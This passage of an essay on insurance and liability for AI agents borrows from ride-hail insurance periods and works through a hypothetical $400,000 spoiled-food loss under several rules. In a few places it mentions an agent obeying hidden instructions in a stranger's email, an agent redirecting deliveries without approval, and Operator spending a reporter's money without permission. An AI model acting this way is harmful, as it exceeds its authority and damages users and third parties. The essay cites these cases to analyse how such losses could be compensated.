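Completed operations cover could apply when an agent's mistake causes physical harm later. Suppose a builder uses an agent to calculate the size of a beam, and the beam fails after the building opens. The builder's cover might pay, unless the policy had one of ISO's exclusions. CG 40 47 excludes these claims from general liability, and CG 35 08 excludes them from a separate policy for products and finished work.

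A plumber stays insured after finishing work on a boiler, and the customer does not become responsible for the boiler simply by accepting it. After handover, claims fall under a different part of the plumber's policy. An insurer could write a policy for agents in the same way, with one part covering tasks in progress and another covering finished work. A dispute about the exact moment of handoff would then be less likely to leave a victim's claim uninsured.

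### One programme for self-driving cars on Uber

Uber's self-driving cars raise a similar problem, because different companies may develop the driving software, run the fleet and manufacture the vehicles. If each had its own insurer, each insurer could blame the other companies. In March 2026, the broker Marsh and ibott, an insurance syndicate run by Apollo at Lloyd's of London, announced the Autonomous Vehicle Insurance Program for Uber. The program, which Leung and colleagues include in their survey, covers developers, fleet operators and manufacturers under a single arrangement with coordinated terms, to avoid gaps between their policies.

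If a driverless car hits a cyclist, the companies may still disagree about whether the software or the brakes failed, but a shared insurance programme should make that disagreement less likely to delay the cyclist's payment. Such a programme goes further than the insurance for human drivers described earlier, which mainly covered a gap between two policies.

A laboratory, a software firm and a shop could in principle share insurance in the same way, but it would be harder to arrange. A ride-hail company can decide which fleets to admit to its app, whereas a small software firm has little power over the laboratory that supplies its model. Shared cover would also be difficult when an agent picks other companies' agents during a job, as in the debt-collection example, because nobody would know in advance which companies to include.

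### A blueprint for insuring agents

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is the most ambitious plan for fixing the market. Its authors include academics and people from AIUC, Anthropic, OpenAI, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon. They do not all endorse every claim, and many work for companies that would benefit from a larger AI insurance market.

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses explicit cover for agents worth billions of dollars by 2030. They say an insurer would test an agent before setting the price, much as a cyber insurer might pay someone to try to break into a customer's network. They say insurers can't just wait for claims data, as they did with cyber insurance, because agents change too quickly for old losses to predict new ones.

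Under the plan, insurers would pool data on incidents, model catastrophes, help set technical standards, write clearer contracts, assess each customer's agents, base premiums partly on test results, monitor the agents and investigate claims. After a serious incident, an insurer might require a technical report before settling. Regulators could also set a date by which insurers must state whether their policies cover AI.

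Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those from failures of upstream model providers. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims at once. The exclusion makes sense for an insurer that might otherwise go bankrupt, but it could create a new gap in coverage. If a new version of the laboratory's model starts obeying hidden instructions and the agent leaks the applicant's papers, the software firm's insurer could blame the model and refuse to pay, even though the firm had bought insurance specifically for its agent.

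For the largest losses, the paper suggests a mutual insurer owned by model developers, bonds that pass catastrophe risk to investors, and government support. They would cover some of the excluded losses, but a small firm may need insurance long before these arrangements exist.

### Will insurers make agents safer?

The blueprint expresses hope that insurers will reward careful businesses and spread good practice. It cites Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. CSIS likewise credits fire insurers with helping to create modern building codes.

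Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had mostly failed to make their customers more secure. The insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked for few precautions and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they may also have helped finance the attackers.

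AI insurers could easily repeat this. AIUC links its insurance to an audit against its own standard. Testudo planned to sell its policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", and a busy shopkeeper might well choose that policy. An insurer that demands more than its competitors could lose the customers it most wants to improve.

CSIS accepts the criticism but blames the lack of good data and independent checks. An insurer that can't tell which model a customer runs, or whether the customer's approval settings work, will struggle to reward careful customers. CSIS proposes licensed organisations that would verify how businesses use AI. Schwarcz and Wolff would have regulators require standardised reports of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data.

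## Would a ride-hail style rule work for AI agents?

A legislature could require someone to insure every AI agent while it is running, with minimum coverage that depends on whether the agent is on standby, doing a task or has handed over its work. No published proposal appears to apply the ride-hail periods to agents in this way, so anyone testing such a "phase rule" would first have to work out its details.

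Several papers have discussed compulsory AI insurance on a different basis. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommended it for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some harms. They thought the case was stronger for agents than for self-driving cars, because any one developer's losses are harder to predict. Three of the seven authors worked for the Aioi insurance group, which already sells cover for AI. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests that regulators set a minimum level of insurance and that insurers charge more for agents that act more independently. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) considers requiring insurance for AI legal services, as some places already do for lawyers, but takes no position on whether this is desirable.

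According to CSIS, the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as in the nuclear power industry. CSIS doubts that nuclear law would suit AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes.

These proposals base the requirement on the kind of system or company involved, not on what an agent was doing when it caused harm.

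### Seven parts of the ride-hail statutes

| Ride-hail rule | Equivalent for agents | Who would carry it | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the app mark each period | Events in the interaction log mark each phase | The deployer | Partly |
| Each period has a minimum amount | Each phase has a minimum amount | The deployer, as the buyer of the insurance | Poorly |
| One policy pays first | The deployer's policy pays first | The deployer's insurer | Well |
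| That insurer defends the claim | The same | The deployer's insurer | Partly |
| The company steps in if the driver's policy has lapsed | The model provider steps in if the deployer's policy has lapsed | The model provider | Only where it controls access to the model |
| Personal insurers may exclude logged-in drivers | Ordinary business insurers may exclude agents | The deployer's and user's other insurers | Yes, but it has come too early |
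| The company shares log-on times after a crash | The deployer shares the log | The deployer, with help from the model provider | Yes, with much more data |

Phases are harder to define for agents than for drivers, partly because an agent can be in several at once. A driver's mistake and the crash usually happen within seconds of each other, in the same period. But an agent's mistake during a task might not hurt anyone until days after handoff, so a statute would have to specify whether the time of the mistake or the time of the harm determines the amount of insurance. It would also have to cover agents that a laboratory is testing, before any customer has switched them on.

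The minimum coverage amounts are the weakest part of the comparison. Legislatures seem to have based the minimums for waiting drivers on those for ordinary motorists, and software has no such figure to copy. Even with that starting point, the amounts are still disputed, and R Street Institute's *Transportation Network Company Insurance* recommends lower limits. Insurers may find it easier to set premiums than legislators do to set minimums. In January 2015, Uber announced a partnership with Metromile to sell a personal policy that covered drivers in the gap period and monitored their driving with a sensor in the car, according to Route Fifty. Insurers could use an agent's log to monitor it in the same way, and Xu and colleagues have tested a similar idea on simulated customers.

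The rule that one policy pays first would work well for AI agents, because the victim would know where to claim without working out who was at fault. The deployer seems best placed to buy that policy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that whoever has the best real-time view of an agent's behaviour can price and reduce its risks, and for a commercial agent this is usually the firm that runs it. Some firms already sell agents with insurance. ElevenLabs launched an insured voice agent in February 2026, after a certification process that included simulated attacks. A legislature could instead let the shop buy the policy, as the ride-hail statutes let drivers do, but the victim would then depend on the shopkeeper to arrange it properly.

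Defending the claim is more complicated. A driver and a ride-hail company usually both want to show that the driver was careful, so they can share a defence. The software firm, the shop and the laboratory would each want to blame the others, so they would need separate lawyers, and the required policy would probably pay only for the software firm's.

The backstop for lapsed policies works in ride-hail because the company can check a driver's insurance before letting the driver log on. A laboratory could likewise check a software firm's insurance before giving it access to a model over the internet, but not if the firm had downloaded the model. Laboratories would probably resist a backstop. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the previous twelve months' fees, according to CSIS, and a backstop would also expose it to strangers' losses. Alternatively, a platform on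 which small firms build agents could arrange insurance for them. Araullo (2026) reports in *Uber gets dedicated AV insurance as driverless ambitions scale* that Uber's programme for self-driving cars does something similar, giving its partners access to liability cover at preferred rates.

Personal car insurers got their exclusion in a deal that required other insurance to pay first. Business insurers already have their AI exclusions without that requirement, so legislators have less to offer them. State regulators could still refuse new exclusions unless replacement cover exists. The written warning to drivers would be easy to copy, with the software firm telling the shop that its ordinary business policy may not cover the agent.

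After an incident, the deployer would have to share the instructions, permissions and approvals behind the harmful act, not just log-on times.

### What the ride-hail legislatures already had

Nearly all drivers already had to carry insurance when states passed ride-hail laws. Massachusetts first required it in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS. The ride-hail laws adjusted that existing duty, but a phase rule for AI agents would create a new one for thousands of software firms, many of which have never had to insure against harm to strangers.

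The ride-hail rule has had trouble spreading even to delivery, the closest industry, where drivers use the same kinds of cars on the same roads. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurance's Problem With Gig Delivery Workers* describes a "dead zone" in which many personal insurers refuse claims because the driver is logged in but has not accepted an order.

A more serious difference is that a victim could always sue the human driver, and the insurance paid what the driver owed. Nobody can sue an agent, so if the software firm, the shop and the laboratory all took reasonable care, there may be nothing for an insurer to pay. Weil and colleagues point out that vicarious liability does not easily solve this, because an employer is liable only if the employee is, and when they wrote, no court had held software liable for a wrong. If a legislature copied only the insurance rules, insurers would owe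 many victims nothing. It could fill the gap by making the deployer liable whenever a person would be liable for doing what the agent did. That would be a new rule of liability, and probably much more controversial than an insurance requirement.

Insurers also had decades of data on what crashes cost. AI losses are less familiar and vary widely. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how, in February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission. CSIS lists a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI-written search summaries. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, concluded in October 2025 that generative AI failed three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether they can insure a risk, including the test for the largest possible loss.

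Car crashes are also mostly independent of each other, whereas one flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of businesses at once. If a flaw led to 10,000 claims of $1 million each, insurers would owe $10 billion. They might then stop offering cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues note that this froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. A shop that lost its cover could keep using its agent if insurance were optional, but a phase rule would require it to switch the agent off. Insurers would then in effect decide whether businesses could use agents at all. Governments have shared the largest losses in similar cases, as the United States did for nuclear power in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002. A compulsory scheme for agents would probably need similar support from the start.

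Uber, Lyft and a few large car insurers could negotiate a model bill together. Three laboratories supply the AI models behind most agents, so they could also negotiate a bill with insurers, but thousands of deployers could not all take part. A deal between laboratories and insurers might well leave small software firms with most of the cost. CSIS reports that even large businesses accept liability terms from the laboratories that they would refuse from other suppliers.

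Finally, unlike a ride-hail driver, an agent built on an openly released model may have no company monitoring it. Weil and colleagues expect insurance requirements to be hard to enforce on users of such models. For example, MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator would probably not have bought a policy even if the law had required one.

Oil shipping suggests a way to enforce the requirement without finding every operator. According to CSIS, nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers without liability insurance, so in 2012 the United States and its allies could cut Iran's oil exports by blocking access to that insurance. Websites and payment companies could likewise refuse agents without proof of insurance. This would fit the certified access that Zhang and Xu propose, but it would also shut out harmless hobbyists. Xu and colleagues, in their survey of the field, mention another option, which is to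 stake money behind an agent. A hobbyist could afford a deposit of a few hundred dollars, but it would cover only small losses.

### A supplier's $400,000 loss

Suppose a legislature required deployers to insure each agent for at least $150,000 on standby and $1 million during a task (all figures here are invented). Task cover would continue after handoff for 72 hours or until the recipient logged a review, whichever came first. The amount of cover available would depend on the agent's phase at the time of the loss.

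The shop's agent can use a food supplier's ordering system. The agent causes the supplier's refrigerated lorries to go to a closed depot, and $400,000 of food spoils. The supplier has a contract with the shop, but none with the software firm or the laboratory. Neither the shop nor the software firm has any money to spare, and the firm's ordinary insurance excludes AI. Assume for now that only the software firm was careless, because it let the agent redirect deliveries without asking anyone.

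| What happened | Insurance available | Supplier receives | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| On standby, the agent followed hidden instructions in a stranger's email | $150,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| During a task, the agent moved the lorries to get the shop's order sooner | $1 million | $400,000 | $0 |
| The agent gave a faulty schedule to an independent dispatcher, who used it 48 hours later without logging a review | $1 million | $400,000 | $0 |
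| The dispatcher used the same schedule after five days | None | $0 | $400,000 |

The supplier loses the same food in every case, but it is left $250,000 short if the agent was on standby. A pedestrian hit by a waiting Uber driver in a state with the model bill is in much the same position. An extra $200,000 of coverage, of the kind California requires, would reduce the shortfall to $50,000, but the supplier would still be better off if the agent had been working.

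The last case is worse, because the supplier loses all its insurance when the dispatcher waits a few more days. The supplier would also lose it if the dispatcher logged a careless review after ten minutes. The supplier could sue the dispatcher, who might have no insurance for failing to spot an AI error. Basing the cover on when the agent made the mistake would solve this. The agent wrote the faulty schedule during a task, so the $1 million policy would apply no matter when the lorries left. The 72-hour limit could still help decide how much the firm's insurer should recover from the dispatcher.

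### The same loss under other rules

The result also depends on who was careless and who can pay. The table below compares the phase rule with ordinary negligence law and with strict liability for the laboratory as developer. In every row except the last, the laboratory can pay in full.

| Who was careless | Negligence law alone | Phase rule, standby | Phase rule, task | Strict liability for the laboratory |
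|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| The software firm | $0 | $150,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
| The software firm, and the laboratory is bankrupt | $0 | $150,000 | $400,000 | $0 |

The phase rule helps when the careless party has no money, a problem compulsory car insurance also addresses. It doesn't help when nobody was careless. Strict liability covers that case but depends on the laboratory being solvent and within reach of the court.

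A legislature could both make the deployer strictly liable and require it to insure that liability. If nobody was careless, the supplier would then receive $150,000 when the agent was on standby and the full $400,000 when it was doing a task.

### Strict liability for developers

As a single rule, strict liability for the laboratory gives the supplier the best outcome in most of these cases. But it would also make the laboratory pay for the software firm's careless settings. The laboratory could seek a contribution from the firm, but this firm has no money. Careful deployers might then pay for careless ones through higher model prices, whereas an insurer could charge the careless firm more.

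Strict liability can also protect fewer people than the term suggests. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would make chatbot providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill has been before an Assembly committee since 19 October 2026. But it would require providers to ensure that their chatbots don't injure "a user", and the supplier was not using the agent. The draft CLAIM Act in Congress, which concerns suits by third parties, is closer to what the supplier needs.

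The usual objection is that small developers would leave the market for fear of bankruptcy. Weil and colleagues, quoting Anat Lior, answer that insurance turns an unpredictable loss into a regular cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that liability without fault generally complements efforts to make companies safer through insurance. Insurers have little reason to demand precautions against harms their customers would never have to pay for. Haykel describes another way to protect developers, by shielding them from claims by their customers but not by strangers. That seems sensible for agents, because the software firm can negotiate with the laboratory and the supplier can't.

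### Liability for whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply

Haykel argues that developers are often best placed to prevent harm because they control a system's design and training, while users usually lack the expertise. In the supplier's case, though, the software firm could probably have prevented the loss most easily, by making the agent ask before redirecting a lorry. The laboratory would have had to retrain the model, and might not have succeeded.

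This test gives every party a reason to take worthwhile precautions. But the supplier would need a trial to apply it, and in this example the firm found responsible couldn't pay.

The cheapest-preventer test is therefore better suited to deciding who should bear the final cost than who should pay first. It can work alongside compulsory insurance, with the software firm's insurer paying the supplier and then trying to recover the money from anyone who could have prevented the loss more cheaply. Haykel points to an American oil-spill fund that also pays first. It compensates victims when those responsible can't or won't pay, then seeks the money from those responsible. A similar fund could also cover the supplier's remaining $250,000, although Haykel warns that nobody has enough data to work out how much companies should contribute. Companies might also take less care if the fund paid for their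 mistakes.

### Leaving it to the courts

Courts can adapt to facts that no legislature predicted, which matters because AI agents are changing quickly. Trout and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that the length of task an agent can complete was doubling roughly every four months. California has kept the same minimum for waiting drivers since 2014, but a minimum for agents could become outdated much sooner.

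But courts make rules only when cases reach judgment, and companies often settle, as Uber did with the Lius. Judges would also have to decide what reasonable care means in an industry with few agreed standards. Haykel suggests legislatures could help by presuming a developer liable if its agent departed from published good practice, unless the developer proved otherwise.

The supplier's own fault could also reduce or defeat its claim. Suppose a court found the supplier 10% at fault for not questioning an instruction to use a closed depot. In most states, it would lose $40,000 of its claim. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, it would lose the whole claim, because those jurisdictions bar recovery by anyone even slightly at fault. Compulsory insurance would not change this unless the statute also changed the rule on fault.

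Even the Trump administration, which prefers existing liability law to new legislation, has not relied on lawsuits alone. On 9 October 2026, its AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, Eastland reports. The task force did not specify what would happen to a company that refused.

### Would the phases cause more disputes?

Every line between phases gives people a reason to argue about which phase an act belongs to. On the disputed night at the shop, the log didn't show whether a stranger's email was part of the oat milk order. If that email had led to the supplier's loss, whether it was part of the order would make a $250,000 difference to the supplier under the invented minimums.

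It would also set the software firm against its own insurer. The firm owes the supplier $400,000 either way, so it would want the loss to count as part of a task, because the insurer would then pay all of it. The insurer would want the loss to count as standby. Since the firm keeps the log, it would have a reason to record the agent as being on a task whenever possible.

Ride-hail has had similar disputes, including Bonni Genzer's over her drive home from a drop-off. NAIC's *Commercial Ride-Sharing* says that determining when a driver is working for hire is a significant concern. It also reports that several states have merged Periods 2 and 3, which removes one boundary that could be disputed.

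The other rules also have boundaries. Negligence depends on what a company should have foreseen, and strict liability depends on who counts as a developer. Yao would match agents' failures to different kinds of insurance, with product liability insurance for agents that use unapproved means, professional insurance for those that give bad advice and special AI cover for those that drift from their task. Those categories seem harder to apply than phases, which at least begin and end with events that a log can record.

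That reply is only partly convincing, because phases add a boundary to dispute and a court would still have to decide other questions, such as whether anyone was careless. A better reply is that a legislature can make less depend on the boundary between phases. It could require the same insurer to cover every phase and to pay the undisputed $150,000 at once. It could also apply the higher minimum when the log is unclear, but the firm would then have a reason to keep a vague log unless its premiums also rose.

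The simplest solution would be to set the same minimum cover for standby and tasks. If both were $1 million, the supplier would receive $400,000 whichever phase the agent was in, and the firm and its insurer would gain nothing by arguing about the email. Deployers would pay more, but perhaps not much more, because a higher limit should add little to the premium if losses on standby are rare. If those losses are common, victims need the money. Handoffs would still need their own rule because another business takes over the work, but basing the cover on when the agent made its mistake would prevent most disputes about how much insurance was available.
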